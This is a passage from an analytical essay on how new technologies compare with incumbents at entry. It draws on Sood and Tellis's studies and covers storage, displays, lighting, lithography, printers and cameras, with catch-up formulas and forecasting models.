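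Optical storage entered the market with about thirty times the density of magnetic storage. A compact disc holds its data in a ring between 25 and 58 millimetres from the centre, an area of about 13.3 square inches. As a computer disc, it held about 650 megabytes, or 5.2 billion bits, which is roughly 390 million bits per square inch. IBM's 3380, one of the most advanced hard disks of the early 1980s, stored about 12 million bits per square inch.

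CD-ROMs, the version of the CD for computers, only arrived around 1985, when hard disks had improved somewhat. Using 1985 as the entry date would roughly halve the gap, but it would still be very large.

How long such a lead lasts depends on how fast each side improves. If the technology behind improves at a continuous rate $g_b$ and the one ahead at $g_a$, a gap of ratio $R$ closes after

$$T = \frac{\ln R}{g_b - g_a}$$

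years. Sood and colleagues estimate the rate for magnetic storage at about 0.28 a year. A CD's density was fixed by its format, so optical storage stood still until a new format came along. With $g_a = 0$ and $R = 32$, hard disks would need about 12 years to catch up, which points to 1994. Hard disks did in fact pass the CD's density at around that time.

Optical discs then regained the lead with the DVD, which launched in late 1996 and stored 4.7 gigabytes in about the same area as a CD, or about 2.8 billion bits per square inch. That was roughly double the density of the best hard disks then on sale, but hard disks overtook it within about two years. When Blu-ray recorders arrived in 2003, at about 15 billion bits per square inch, hard disks already stored around four times as much in the same area. The best hard disks now hold well over a trillion bits per square inch, at least fifty times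 the density of a Blu-ray layer. Flash memory is now a more serious rival to hard disks than optical discs are.

These histories fit what Sood and colleagues found about how often technologies improve and by how much. In their model, optical media improve by a factor of about 3.6 at a time, with nearly eleven years between improvements. Magnetic media improve by only about 40 percent at a time, but every fifteen months, which compounds to roughly a twentyfold gain over the same eleven years. Optical improvements are probably so far apart largely because a new disc format only works if many companies make compatible discs and players. A hard disk is a sealed unit, so its maker can change the recording method without needing other companies to adopt it.

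Whether magneto-optical discs started out worse depends on which rival they are compared with. An early 5.25-inch disc held about 325 megabytes a side, or roughly 200 million bits per square inch. This was several times the density of hard disks but only about half that of the CD, the densest technology available at the time.

Its attraction was that users could erase and rewrite it, unlike a CD-ROM. Sood and Tellis call this mutability. The CD's advantage over the hard disk was that a factory could stamp out copies cheaply. For everyday work, the hard disk was still much faster than either at finding and changing files, an advantage that density doesn't measure.

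### Displays

In displays, the cathode-ray tube (CRT), which fires electrons at a phosphor-coated screen, was the benchmark for resolution from the 1930s onward. Newer display technologies started out with lower resolution, as the previous section described.

The liquid crystal display (LCD) took longest to catch up. Sood and colleagues date its entry to 1967 and find that it first passed the CRT in 1996. The CRT regained the lead for a few years before the LCD passed it for good in 2001.

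The specifications of individual screens support those dates fairly well. Around 1996, laptop makers began using 12.1-inch LCDs with 1,024 by 768 pixels, which is about 106 pixels per inch, or 11,200 per square inch. The phosphor dots or stripes on a fine CRT monitor were about 0.22 to 0.24 millimetres apart, allowing roughly 11,000 to 13,000 pixels per square inch. The two were so close that a small improvement in either could have changed which one led. In 2001 IBM introduced the T220, a 22-inch LCD monitor with 204 pixels per inch, or about 41,600 per square inch, more than three times what a good CRT could show.

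Sony kept investing in CRTs after 1996 and brought out flat-screen versions of its Trinitron tube, while Samsung backed LCDs and became the largest maker of LCD monitors. Sood and colleagues treat Sony's choice as a mistake that better forecasting might have prevented. But based on resolution alone, Sony had little reason to abandon the CRT between 1996 and 2001. The compactness of LCDs was a stronger reason to switch.

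The size of the LCD's gap at entry is much less certain. One way to estimate it is to work backward 29 years from the 1996 crossing, using the growth rates in Sood and colleagues' results. In their own model, LCDs improve at about 0.15 a year and CRTs at 0.10, which implies that the LCD started with about a quarter of the CRT's resolution. A simpler exponential fit gives rates of 0.21 and 0.19, which implies that it started with a little over half.

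Both estimates probably overrate the LCD. The earliest LCDs showed numerals built from a few bars, as on a digital watch, and had hardly any pixels. The date is also doubtful, since RCA, which developed the first LCDs, did not announce them publicly until 1968.

Two other entry dates in the 2012 paper, 1971 for organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs) and 1984 for plasma screens, look worse. The first commercial OLED display appeared in a Pioneer car stereo in 1997, whereas Owens-Illinois was selling plasma panels for computer terminals in 1971. The two rows may be switched. The same table has similar mistakes, listing printers under data transfer, and cables and wireless under printers. Correcting the dates would not change the finding that both technologies started out worse than the ones they challenged, but it would change the growth rates, because OLEDs had far less time to improve if they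 entered in 1997 rather than 1971.

Plasma was best known for large televisions. An early 42-inch model from the late 1990s had 852 by 480 pixels, or about 540 per square inch, around one twentieth the density of a good CRT monitor. It had a big picture and was thin enough to hang on a wall. Viewers sat across the room, so the coarse pixels mattered much less than they would have on a desktop monitor.

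Sony's XEL-1 of 2007, the first OLED television, had about 100 pixels per inch, half as many as IBM's T220 LCD monitor had six years earlier. OLEDs need no separate lamp behind the screen, so they can be very thin and use little power when most of the picture is dark. The OLED screens in Apple's Vision Pro headset now have about 3,400 pixels per inch, more than sixteen times as many as the T220.

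### The size of the gap and what came after

The estimates for all three markets range from a thousandfold handicap to a thirtyfold lead.

| New technology | Compared with | Performance at entry, as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Incandescent bulb, 1879 | Open-air arc lamp | about 1/18 |
| Cooper Hewitt mercury lamp, 1901 | Open-air arc lamp | about 0.6 |
| Low-pressure sodium lamp, 1932 | Cooper Hewitt lamp | 3.3 |
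| Coloured LED, 1965 | High-pressure sodium lamp | 1/200 to 1/1,000 |
| White LED, 1996 | Low-pressure sodium lamp | about 1/37 |
| Optical disc, 1982 | Hard disk | about 30 |
| Magneto-optical disc, 1986 | Optical disc | about 1/2 |
| LCD, 1967 | CRT | 1/2 to 1/4, possibly far less |
| Plasma television, late 1990s | CRT monitor | about 1/20 |
| OLED television, 2007 | LCD monitor | about 1/4 |

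The gap at entry was a poor guide to what happened later. The LED had the largest handicap in the table and now leads its market. Optical discs had the largest advantage but lost it within about twelve years. Low-pressure sodium started only about three times ahead of the Cooper Hewitt lamp but stayed at or near the top for decades.

This is partly because the time needed to catch up is proportional to the logarithm of the initial gap. For a given difference in growth rates, a thousandfold gap takes only three times as long to close as a tenfold one. Halving that difference doubles the wait. Someone judging the white LED's prospects in 1996 would have learned more from its rate of improvement than from its efficiency of 5 lumens per watt.

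## How often does the lead change hands?

If a new technology starts out behind the old one, improves faster and permanently overtakes it, their performance curves should cross exactly once. Sood and Tellis (2005) found a single crossing in four of their ten pairs of technologies. Three pairs never crossed, and three crossed more than once. The first crossing took 6.3 years on average.

Even the four pairs that crossed only once may not all be cases of a newcomer starting behind and then overtaking. At least six of the ten newcomers entered above their predecessors, so at most four entered below, yet seven pairs crossed. Unless the article counted a newcomer's arrival in the lead as a crossing, the first crossing in at least three of those seven pairs came when the old technology overtook a newcomer that had started ahead. The average also leaves out the three pairs that never crossed. For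 both reasons, 6.3 years is a poor estimate of how long a newcomer that starts behind will take to catch up.

### Crossings in the larger study

Sood and Tellis use "technology disruption" to mean that a new technology overtakes the dominant one on the primary dimension. Among their 36 technologies, they found four cases of repeated disruption, in which a technology that had lost the lead regained it. Two were in computer memory and two in lighting.

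The count of four cases may be too low. The larger study includes the four markets of the 2005 article, where three pairs of technologies had crossed repeatedly, but it has only two repeated cases outside lighting. The change of benchmark could explain part of this, because the larger study ignores two technologies that trade places behind the leader. The larger study also has no repeated case in monitors, although Sood and colleagues later reported that the CRT briefly won the lead back from the LCD. But the two lighting cases depend on the disputed history of arc and gas discharge lamps. Repeated crossings occur, but these records don't give a reliable rate.

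The larger study is more useful for asking how often a newcomer that starts behind ever gets ahead. Its percentages imply that 20 of the 36 technologies overtook the dominant one at some point, and that only six of those 20 had entered below. The other 14 had entered above, and Sood and Tellis presumably counted most of them as overtaking the old technology on arrival. (Another five entered above but do not appear in the count, perhaps because they were the first in their markets and had no rival to overtake.)

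Of the 17 technologies that started out worse than the dominant technology, 11 had not passed it by the end of the records. Six of the 36 technologies studied started out worse and later overtook the dominant one, the sequence that the older literature treated as normal.

The LED was one of the 11, but it has since passed every other kind of lamp, which raises the count to at least seven of 17. It took four decades or more, so a technology that still trails after thirty years has not necessarily failed.

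### One crossing under steady growth

The catch-up formula applied earlier to hard disks and CDs assumes that both technologies improve at constant rates. It follows from setting their performance at time $t$ equal:

$$P_{old}\,e^{g_{old}t} = P_{new}\,e^{g_{new}t}$$

Here each $P$ is a technology's performance at the start and each $g$ is its growth rate. If the two rates differ, this equation has one solution, so steady growth allows only one crossing. If the new technology starts behind and improves more slowly, the solution is negative, so the two never cross.

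Sood and colleagues estimate that a typical improvement in LCDs adds 0.50 to the natural logarithm of their resolution and that 3.29 years pass between improvements, which averages 0.152 a year. For CRTs the figures are 0.38 and 3.59 years, or 0.106 a year. If the LCD starts with half the CRT's resolution, it catches up after

$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{0.152-0.106} \approx 15 \text{ years}$$

This answer is sensitive to small errors, because the formula divides by a small difference between two uncertain rates. With the exponential fit's rates of 0.21 and 0.19, the wait becomes 35 years. If the errors in those two rates are independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.06, so the crossing could come in as little as 12 years or never. These estimates also draw on decades of data, which nobody has when a technology first goes on sale.

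### Improvement in steps

Sood and Tellis found that performance typically stayed flat for years and then jumped, and that most of the 36 technologies did not follow an S-curve. Because of these jumps, the lead can change hands repeatedly even when the newcomer improves faster on average.

The LCD and CRT estimates can illustrate this. Let the LCD's resolution rise by 65 percent every 3.29 years and the CRT's by 46 percent every 3.59 years, with no change in between. The CRT starts at 100 and the LCD at 50. These are the years in which the lead changes:

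| Year | CRT | LCD | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | CRT |
| 9.9 | 214 | 224 | LCD |
| 10.8 | 313 | 224 | CRT |
| 13.2 | 313 | 369 | LCD |
| 14.4 | 457 | 369 | CRT |
| 16.5 | 457 | 609 | LCD |
| 18.0 | 669 | 609 | CRT |
| 19.7 | 669 | 1,004 | LCD |

The lead changes seven times. The LCD first pulls ahead after 9.9 years, loses the lead within a year, and takes it for good after 19.7 years. Over a typical wait of three and a half years, the LCD gains about 17 percent on the CRT, but a single CRT improvement raises its performance by 46 percent. Until the LCD's lead is large enough, one such improvement can put the CRT back in front.

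Nothing in this example is random, and the CRT makers don't respond to the LCD. So a recovery alone is not evidence that the threat from a newcomer made anyone work harder.

The example also suggests why counts of crossings are uncertain. Sood and colleagues have records for 804 of the 901 technology-years in their sample, and where two sources disagreed about a year, they chose the value more consistent with the rest of the series. A missing record or a value chosen to fit the series could hide a lead that lasted only a few months.

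### The Step And Wait model

Sood and colleagues built a forecasting model on this pattern of jumps and pauses and called it Step And Wait. It draws both the size of each step and the length of each wait from gamma distributions, a flexible family for quantities that cannot be negative. In simplified notation, the expected size of technology $i$'s step number $j$, and the expected wait before the next one, are

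$$E(J_{ij}) = M a_i\, e^{\,rT_{ij} + \dots} \qquad E(T_{i,j+1}) = K b_i\, e^{\,sJ_{ij} + \dots}$$

Here $J$ is the size of a step and $T$ is the wait before it. $M$ and $K$ set general levels for all technologies, while $a_i$ and $b_i$ describe one technology's typical step and wait. The parameter $r$ links a step to the wait before it, and $s$ links a wait to the step before it. The dots stand for other influences, such as the year of introduction and the number of competing technologies.

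The values of $a_i$ and $b_i$ come from distributions that all the technologies share. The forecast for a brand-new technology therefore relies on the histories of the other technologies, then comes to rely mostly on its own history once it has a long record.

To test the model, Sood and colleagues forecast the years 2005 to 2009 for 25 technologies in six markets, using only earlier data. They ran most of the rival models both with and without the other influences. The table gives the median error on a logarithmic scale.

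| Forecast | Without other influences | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta (jumps) | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic (S-curve) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass (S-curve) | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz (S-curve) | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II (jumps) | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential (steady growth) | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The "no change" forecast repeats the last recorded performance for five years. It did better than every other model in the table, including all the S-curves, except Step And Wait. Its error of 0.24 means it was off by about 27 percent, compared with 14 percent for the best version of Step And Wait. On a second measure, which scales each error to the technology's level of performance, "no change" had an error of 6 percent and the same version of Step And Wait had 7 percent. Step And Wait, the more elaborate model, is probably better, but not by much.

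Predicting "no change" does well because technologies often go years without improving. Step And Wait had no error for five of the 25 technologies, including arc discharge lamps and optical storage, almost certainly because they stayed the same for all five years, as the model predicted. But a forecast can be right about many years without change and still miss the jump that changes the lead. For LEDs, which were about to pass the other lamps, Step And Wait was typically off by a factor of four, and every rival model in the published comparison by a factor of at least three.

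Sood and colleagues suggest that the model could have helped General Motors, which spent more than a billion dollars on hydrogen fuel cells before lithium-ion batteries overtook them. But their own estimates of growth rates, taken alone, seem to support the company's choice. They put improvement at 0.19 a year for fuel cells and 0.06 for galvanic cells, the class that includes lithium-ion batteries.

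Recently introduced technologies improved in larger steps and after shorter waits than older ones. The correlation between growth rate and calendar time was above 0.6. Faster improvement gives a newcomer that starts behind a better chance of catching up. This is consistent with the larger sample of 36 technologies, in which 12 of the 18 introduced after 1960 overtook the dominant one, compared with eight of the 18 introduced earlier, even though the later ones had less time to do so.

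### Why old technologies recover

Innovation scholars often attribute an older technology's recovery to renewed effort to improve it. They call this the "sailing ship effect", after the claim that shipbuilders greatly improved sailing ships once steamships threatened them. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) cites other cases that Utterback and Kim collected. Home iceboxes improved dramatically when electric refrigerators appeared, as did steam locomotives when diesel-electric ones arrived. Better gas lighting nearly bankrupted Edison's young electric company.

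The timing of the improvements in these cases doesn't establish what caused them. The economist Sandro Mendonça argued in 2013 that the effect does not hold even for sailing ships, because they were already improving before steam became a serious competitor.

Sood and colleagues tested a broader version of the idea by asking whether competition spurs engineers to make breakthroughs or spreads money and researchers too thinly. They found that technologies with more competitors improved in smaller steps and after longer waits, which favours the second view. The number of competitors is a crude measure of threat, and an average can hide individual recoveries, but the result is evidence against the idea that old technologies generally improve faster when challenged.

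#### Lithography and its complements

Chip making offers a better-documented recovery. In optical lithography, a machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, called a resist. Primary performance is resolution, the size of the smallest feature the machine can print, so a smaller number is better. Henderson explains it with the Rayleigh criterion,

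$$\text{resolution} = \frac{k_1 \lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ (numerical aperture) measures the size of the lens, and $k_1$ depends on the resist and other parts of the process. In the late 1970s, experts thought the shortest practical wavelength was about 0.24 micrometres. They put the largest practical aperture at 0.167 and $k_1$ at 1, which gives a limit of 1.44 micrometres. They expected machines using X-rays or beams of electrons to take over during the 1980s.

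Chip makers' needs limited the lens aperture. A larger aperture sharpens the image but reduces the depth of focus ($0.5\lambda/NA^2$), the range of distances over which the image stays sharp. Chip makers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, and setting $0.5\lambda/NA^2 = 3\lambda/NA$ gives $NA = 0.167$. As they learned to control their factories more tightly, they accepted a ratio of one to one, which allows an aperture of 0.5. Meanwhile, Nikon and Canon learned to design and make larger lenses. These changes lowered the resolution limit to 0.48 micrometres, and better masks and resists, which brought $k_1$ to 0.5 in research settings, then halved it.

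The supposed limit thus moved by a factor of six, even though the assumed wavelength didn't change. Much of the gain came from improvements in complementary technologies and users' skill, which the early forecasts had treated as fixed. It isn't clear that the threat from X-ray machines caused any of it. The industry already relied on optical machines, which gave suppliers enough reason to improve them.

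Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, examined ten generations of lithography machines that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. Most were versions of optical lithography, so they do not count as separate technologies by Sood and Tellis's definition. Each launched with better resolution than the dominant generation at the time, but they fared very differently.

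| Did the new generation need major advances in masks or resists? | Could the old generation still improve much? | New generations | Time to outsell the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Proximity, projection, G-line, 193 nm immersion | 3 years on average |
| No | Yes | I-line | 7 years |
| Yes | No | Electron beam, X-ray | Never |
| Yes | Yes | 248 nm, 193 nm, 157 nm | More than 11 years on average; 157 nm never did |

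G-line machines kept improving for six years after the I-line generation arrived to challenge them. The 248-nanometre machines, which challenged I-line in turn, first sold in 1988, but they needed a new kind of resist, and research on it didn't peak until 1994. Meanwhile, a new mask technique improved I-line resolution from 500 nanometres to 350, which raised the standard the 248-nanometre machines had to beat.

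Adner and Kapoor judged an old generation's potential to improve by how much it improved after the challenger appeared. But a generation that stayed in use for some unrelated reason would also have had more time to improve, so long use may partly explain the improvement rather than result from it. The need for new masks and resists is a more convincing obstacle, because chip makers can't use a sharper image without a resist that can record it.

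Researchers used electron beams to draw lines less than 100 nanometres wide as early as 1960, but neither electron beams nor X-rays displaced optical machines. Fabian Pease, an electron-beam researcher, concludes from their failure that a newcomer must be ten times better. But chip makers switched to some new optical generations within about three years, for much smaller gains, when they could keep using their existing masks and resists. A newcomer may need to be roughly ten times better when everything around the machine has to change too.

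#### Borrowing from the newcomer

An old technology can also improve by taking ideas from the new one. In *Intergenerational Hybrids*, Furr and Snow (2015) studied carburettor makers during a change of technology in their industry. Companies that built hybrids of the old and new technologies gained knowledge that helped them with the old one, which Furr and Snow call a "spillback". They also went on to make better products in the new generation. More capable companies may have been more likely to build hybrids, which would explain some of the difference.

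### Coexistence

An old technology can lose the lead in performance and still keep most of its customers. Sood and Tellis note that incandescent bulbs dominated lighting sales for decades after more efficient lamps appeared, and that dot matrix printers survived alongside laser and inkjet models. In *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies*, Furr and Snow describe retreating to a niche as a standard response to a new technology, along with extending the old one and building hybrids.

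Sales leadership also changed hands less often than performance leadership. Sood and Tellis found no market in which the leading firm or the best-selling technology lost its position and later regained it. In their model, a change of leading firm followed the change in performance by about ten years.

*Leapfrogging, Cannibalization, and Survival During Disruptive Technological Change* (Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James, 2022) explains why old and new technologies coexist by separating the decision to adopt the new one from the decision to give up the old one. Many models combine these decisions, but buyers make them at different rates. If buyers give up the old technology slowly, many households own both, and rising sales of the new one are a poor guide to how soon the old one will disappear.

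### Did the starting position predict the outcome?

Sood and Tellis also tested whether a technology's position at entry predicted "firm disruption", in which a firm using the new technology overtakes the market leader in share. They used a hazard model, which estimates how likely an event is at each moment if it has not happened yet. In simplified form,

$$\ln h_i(t) = b(t) + \alpha_L L_i + \alpha_E E_i + \dots + \lambda_i$$

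where $h_i(t)$ is the hazard for technology $i$ at age $t$ and $b(t)$ is a baseline that varies with age. $L_i$ equals 1 if the technology entered below, $E_i$ equals 1 if an entrant firm introduced it, and $\lambda_i$ covers unexplained differences. The dots stand for price, firm size, order of entry and the technology's improvement over the previous year.

The estimate for $\alpha_L$ is −2.60. Since $e^{-2.60}$ is about 0.07, the hazard of firm disruption was 93 percent lower when a new technology started out worse than the one it challenged, other things being equal. Sood and Tellis read disruption theory as predicting a higher hazard in that case.

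This estimate deserves little weight, because the percentages in the paper imply only eight firm disruptions and the model for them has about a dozen parameters. The raw rates also point in the opposite direction. Disruption was more common among technologies that entered below (5 of 17, or 29 percent) than among those that entered above (3 of 19, or 16 percent). Both results can be right, because the model compares technologies that are improving equally fast, and at equal speed the one that started further back is less likely to get ahead. But a forecaster can't make that comparison when a technology enters, because its rate of improvement isn't yet known.

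Sood and Tellis tested their model by leaving out one technology at a time and predicting its fate from the others. Using what was known at entry, the model correctly predicted five of the eight firm disruptions (63 percent) and 20 of the 28 cases without one (71 percent). It was right in 25 of the 36 cases overall, but always predicting no disruption would have been right in 28.

The counts also partly support Christensen. All eight firm disruptions involved technologies that had overtaken the dominant one in performance. Of the six technologies that started behind and then overtook it, five also displaced the leading firm, compared with three of the 14 that started ahead. Chance would produce a gap this large in that direction only about 2 percent of the time, but the sample is tiny and nobody planned the comparison in advance. The gap fits the idea that market leaders are most vulnerable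 to a technology they once had good reason to dismiss, though most such technologies never caught up.

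## Does the answer depend on how performance is measured?

Every count so far compares the technologies' best products on one measure per market. A small change to the imaginary water purifier market shows how much the results can depend on that choice.

Suppose nobody ever invented the ultraviolet purifier. Clay filters have improved as far as they can, and the best one purifies 80 litres an hour, costs $200 and weighs 10 kilograms. Most households own a simpler model that purifies 40 litres an hour and costs $50. A company launches the first membrane purifier, which pushes water through a sheet with microscopic pores. It purifies 60 litres an hour, costs $150 and weighs 2 kilograms.

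| Measure | Clay | Membrane | Membrane enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best product, litres per hour | 80 | 60 | below |
| Typical product, litres per hour | 40 | 60 | above |
| Best product, hourly litres per dollar | 0.40 | 0.40 | level |
| Typical product, hourly litres per dollar | 0.80 | 0.40 | below |
| Best product, output and lightness combined | 0.60 | 0.88 | above |

The last row averages two scores, output as a share of 80 litres and lightness as 2 kilograms divided by the device's weight. If output instead counts for a share $w$ of the total and lightness for $1-w$, the clay filter scores $0.2 + 0.8w$ and the membrane $1 - 0.25w$. The membrane is then ahead unless buyers make $w$ greater than about 0.76. That threshold depends on an arbitrary scoring rule. Scoring lightness as $1 - m/20$, where $m$ is the device's weight in kilograms, would lower it to about 0.62.

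Sood and Tellis avoid this problem by comparing technologies on a single attribute. For example, 60 litres is less than 80 litres whatever the units or scale. But their method leaves out everything else that buyers care about.

### The best result, and who reports it

Sources can disagree about how well a technology performs even on a single attribute. Sood and Stremersch (2010), in *Deviation Among Technology Reviews*, note that researchers in this field usually use the best figure reported so far, which generally comes from the manufacturer. That suits a study of the technical frontier, but it means recorded performance can never fall, even if the manufacturer withdraws the product or later tests contradict the claim.

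Sood and Stremersch examined the problem using statins, drugs that lower LDL cholesterol. All statins block the same enzyme, so they are closer to versions of one technology than to separate technologies, but medical journals provide unusually good records of their performance. Sood and Stremersch found 171 published clinical trials and meta-analyses with usable results for seven statins. The reported reduction in cholesterol for one of them, atorvastatin, ranged from 8 to 64 percent.

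When rosuvastatin entered the market in 2003, it performed better than atorvastatin in manufacturer-sponsored studies but worse in independent ones. Funding had no measurable effect, however, once Sood and Stremersch allowed for how the studies were designed. Results were better at higher doses and worse in longer studies and in those published later. Sood and Stremersch suggest that early trials recruit the patients a drug suits best. If so, a new drug may look better at entry than it will a few years later.

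How performance is measured matters most for painkillers, which are only three of the 36 technologies in the larger sample. Tests of storage density or screen resolution are less open to dispute.

### Performance per dollar

Sood and Tellis also tried other measures. In their 2005 article, they used benefits per dollar in three markets and combined several attributes in two. For the larger study, they repeated the printer analysis using resolution per dollar. By that measure, four of the five technologies (dot matrix, laser, inkjet and thermal printing) entered below the dominant one, and the pen plotter entered above it. Only inkjet later overtook the dominant technology, passing dot matrix in 1987.

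Sood and Tellis describe these results as consistent with their main findings. That is true of their hypotheses about firms and prices, since incumbents introduced three of the four technologies that entered below the dominant one, and none of the four was cheaper than it. But four out of five entered below, well above the 47 percent in the full sample. Printers are only one market, but this result fits the old expectation quite well.

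A new technology starts out ahead on performance per dollar only if its advantage in performance is proportionally larger than its extra cost. Hewlett-Packard's first LaserJet, in 1984, cost $3,495 and printed 300 dots per inch in each direction. A dot matrix printer of that period might have printed 120 by 72 dots per inch and cost $600. The laser printer had about ten times as many dots per square inch for about six times the price, so it was ahead per dollar. Along a single line, though, it had only two and a half times as many dots, so by that measure it was behind. The laser printer is sharper by either measure, but the choice between them can reverse the ranking per dollar.

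Sood and Tellis use dots per square inch and still place laser printing below, presumably because the first laser printers cost much more than the LaserJet. The Xerox 9700, introduced in 1977, cost several hundred thousand dollars. It also printed two pages a second and could serve a whole company, but resolution per dollar doesn't measure either advantage.

A more basic objection is that value per dollar is a less natural measure for printers, the market in which Sood and Tellis tried it, than for lighting, storage and data transfer. It makes sense to ask how much light a dollar buys because two small lamps can give as much light as one large one, but a second coarse printer does not make a page any sharper.

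Of the 36 technologies, 15 were worse and more expensive than the ones they challenged, so they offered less performance per dollar when they entered, while two were better and cheaper and so offered more. The counts of price and performance don't show whether the other 19 offered less or more. The share that started out worse per dollar is therefore between 15 and 34 of the 36, or 42 to 94 percent.

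Most of that range comes from the 17 technologies that were better but more expensive. If their higher prices usually outweighed their better performance, most new technologies started out as worse value for money. The finding that about half started out ahead applies only to performance.

### What lumens per watt leaves out

Lumens per watt measures how efficiently a lamp uses electricity, but a household also has to buy the lamp. If a lamp costs $P$ dollars, lasts $H$ hours and gives $L$ lumens, a million lumen-hours of light cost

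$$C = 10^6\left(\frac{P}{HL} + \frac{p}{1000\,\eta}\right)$$

where $p$ is the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity and $\eta$ is the lamp's efficacy in lumens per watt. Efficacy appears only in the second term.

In 2012 Philips began selling an LED bulb that cost about $60 and gave 940 lumens from 10 watts, more than six times the efficacy of an ordinary 60-watt bulb that gave 850 lumens. Whether the LED was the better buy depended on how long the buyer would use it. If it lasted 25,000 hours and electricity cost 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, a million lumen-hours cost about $3.80, counting both the bulb and the electricity. The same amount of light from ordinary bulbs, which cost 50 cents each and lasted 1,000 hours, would have cost about $9. But for a tenant who expected to leave the bulbs behind after 1,000 hours of use, the LED's light would have cost about $65 per million lumen-hours.

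The cost formula also leaves out the quality of the light. The colour rendering index measures how natural the colours of objects look under a lamp. Incandescent bulbs score about 100, while low-pressure sodium lamps, which were among the most efficient for decades, score below zero.

In a 1996 history of lighting, the economist William Nordhaus argued that official price indices had badly understated how much cheaper light had become, because they tracked the prices of lamps and fuel rather than the price of the light they produced. He put the efficacy of an 1883 carbon-filament bulb at 2.6 lumens per watt, about ten times that of a gas flame. By that measure, the bulb started out far better than gas lighting, its main rival in the home.

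The bulb had no such lead on price. Edison's first customers in New York paid about 24 cents a kilowatt-hour, so 1,000 lumen-hours cost them about 9 cents. Gas cost less than a tenth as much per unit of energy, which cancelled out the bulb's greater efficiency. Edison aimed to match the price of gaslight, and his customers probably paid about as much as they would have for gas, or somewhat more.

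### What storage density leaves out

Sood and Tellis name capacity as the primary dimension of storage performance but measure it as density, in megabytes per square inch. Density and total capacity can give opposite rankings. Optical discs entered the market with about thirty times the density of IBM's 3380 hard disk, but the 3380 stacked many platters in one cabinet and held about 2.5 gigabytes, almost four times as much as a CD. It also found data in a few hundredths of a second, while early CD-ROM drives took half a second or more.

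A CD-ROM drive cost around $1,000 and a 3380 around $100,000, so the CD offered far more capacity per dollar to anyone who only needed to read data. Optical storage therefore started out better on density and capacity per dollar, but worse on capacity per device and access time. The most important measure depended on the buyer's purpose, such as publishing an encyclopedia or running a bank's accounts.

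Memory chips are a more extreme case. Intel's 1103, introduced in 1970, stored perhaps a tenth as many bits per square inch as the best hard disks of its day, but it retrieved them about 100,000 times faster. Computers therefore used chips for working memory and disks for long-term storage, and density was a poor measure of how useful such a chip was.

### Price, performance and new attributes

The table sets the eight combinations of performance, price and added attributes from Utterback and Acee beside the counts from the larger study.

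| Traditional performance | Price | Better on added attributes | Worse on added attributes | Count in Sood and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Lower | Hard disk drive | Wafer board instead of plywood | 2 |
| Worse | Higher | Digital camera | Wartime substitutes | 15 |
| Better | Lower | Compact disc | Oriented strand board instead of plywood | 2 |
| Better | Higher | Fuel injection | Electronic calculator | 17 |

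The counts do not distinguish between the two columns of examples. Most of the technologies counted probably belong in the first, because Sood and Tellis found that new technologies almost always introduced a new attribute. Products in the second column can still sell. Wafer board, a panel of pressed wood flakes, took a small share of the plywood market when raw material was scarce. Petrol made from coal, which costs more and has no compensating advantage, needed a war or an embargo to sell.

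Some of the examples are debatable. Utterback and Acee classify the compact disc as cheaper than the vinyl album, but discs initially cost roughly twice as much as LPs. They also classify the small hard drives that Christensen studied as cheaper, yet elsewhere in the same paper describe smaller drives as "much slower and more expensive" at first. Both descriptions can be right, because a small drive could cost less than a large one but more per megabyte. Someone who wanted to put a drive in a desktop computer would have cared more about the price of the whole drive.

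Definitions of disruption also differ on price. Govindarajan and Kopalle (2006), in *Disruptiveness of Innovations*, include a lower price in their definition of a disruptive innovation, and at most two of the 36 technologies meet it. Sandström's doctoral thesis, *A revised perspective on Disruptive Innovation* (2010), uses another definition from the same two scholars that does not mention price. All 17 technologies that entered below the existing technology's performance could meet that definition, provided they offered something new. Sood and Tellis report that cheap, inferior newcomers were rare. A defender of disruption theory can reply that the 15 expensive, inferior newcomers also count, but only by dropping lower price from the definition.

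Govindarajan and Kopalle also asked senior executives in 199 business units how disruptive their innovations were. Their answers suggested that disruptiveness is distinct from how radical a technology is, though the two were moderately correlated (0.48). The survey can't show how often low prices and poor performance go together, because its description of disruption already combined them.

Early digital cameras sold even though they took worse pictures than film cameras and were more expensive. In *High-end disruptive technologies with an inferior performance*, Sandström (2011) uses three case studies to explain why such products succeed among demanding customers, and finds that they can make up for poor performance by removing work. Sandström explains that digital photography started at the high end of the market because customers there would accept lower image quality to avoid using film.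 Kodak's first digital camera for press photographers, released in 1991, cost about $20,000 and recorded 1.3 million pixels, far less detail than film could hold, but it let photographers send pictures to the newspaper without developing film.

For heavy users, the expensive digital camera may even have been cheaper overall. Suppose it cost $18,000 more than a film camera, and each picture on film cost 40 cents to take and develop. The digital camera would pay for itself after 45,000 pictures, which would take 90 weeks for someone who took 500 a week and 225 years for a family that took 200 a year.

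Sandström adds in his thesis that a customer is often a group of people with different skills and incentives. If a new camera gets pictures to a newspaper editor an hour sooner but makes the darkroom technician unnecessary, the two are unlikely to agree on which camera is better.

### When buyers have enough

All these comparisons count extra performance as a benefit, even when the user doesn't need it. As with the ultraviolet purifier, a household that needs only 40 litres an hour loses nothing by choosing the membrane over a clay filter that gives 80.

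Buyers have different thresholds. If households' needs were spread evenly between 20 and 100 litres an hour, the membrane would supply all the water half of them could use. The rest would need more than it supplies and would do better with the clay filter. It would therefore be more accurate to say that the membrane performs worse for half the market than to call it worse overall.

Screens provide a real example, because there is a limit to the detail people can see. Someone with normal eyesight can just distinguish points one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart. From a distance $d$, pixels therefore blend together when their spacing is less than

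$$s = d \tan(1/60^\circ)$$

An early 42-inch plasma television had pixels about 1.1 millimetres apart, so a viewer could not make them out from more than about 3.8 metres away. Its low pixel density was no disadvantage to someone on a sofa at that distance. At a desk, 60 centimetres from the screen, a viewer can make out pixels more than about 0.17 millimetres apart. Even good cathode-ray monitors were coarser than that in the mid-1990s, so computer users could still benefit from sharper screens.

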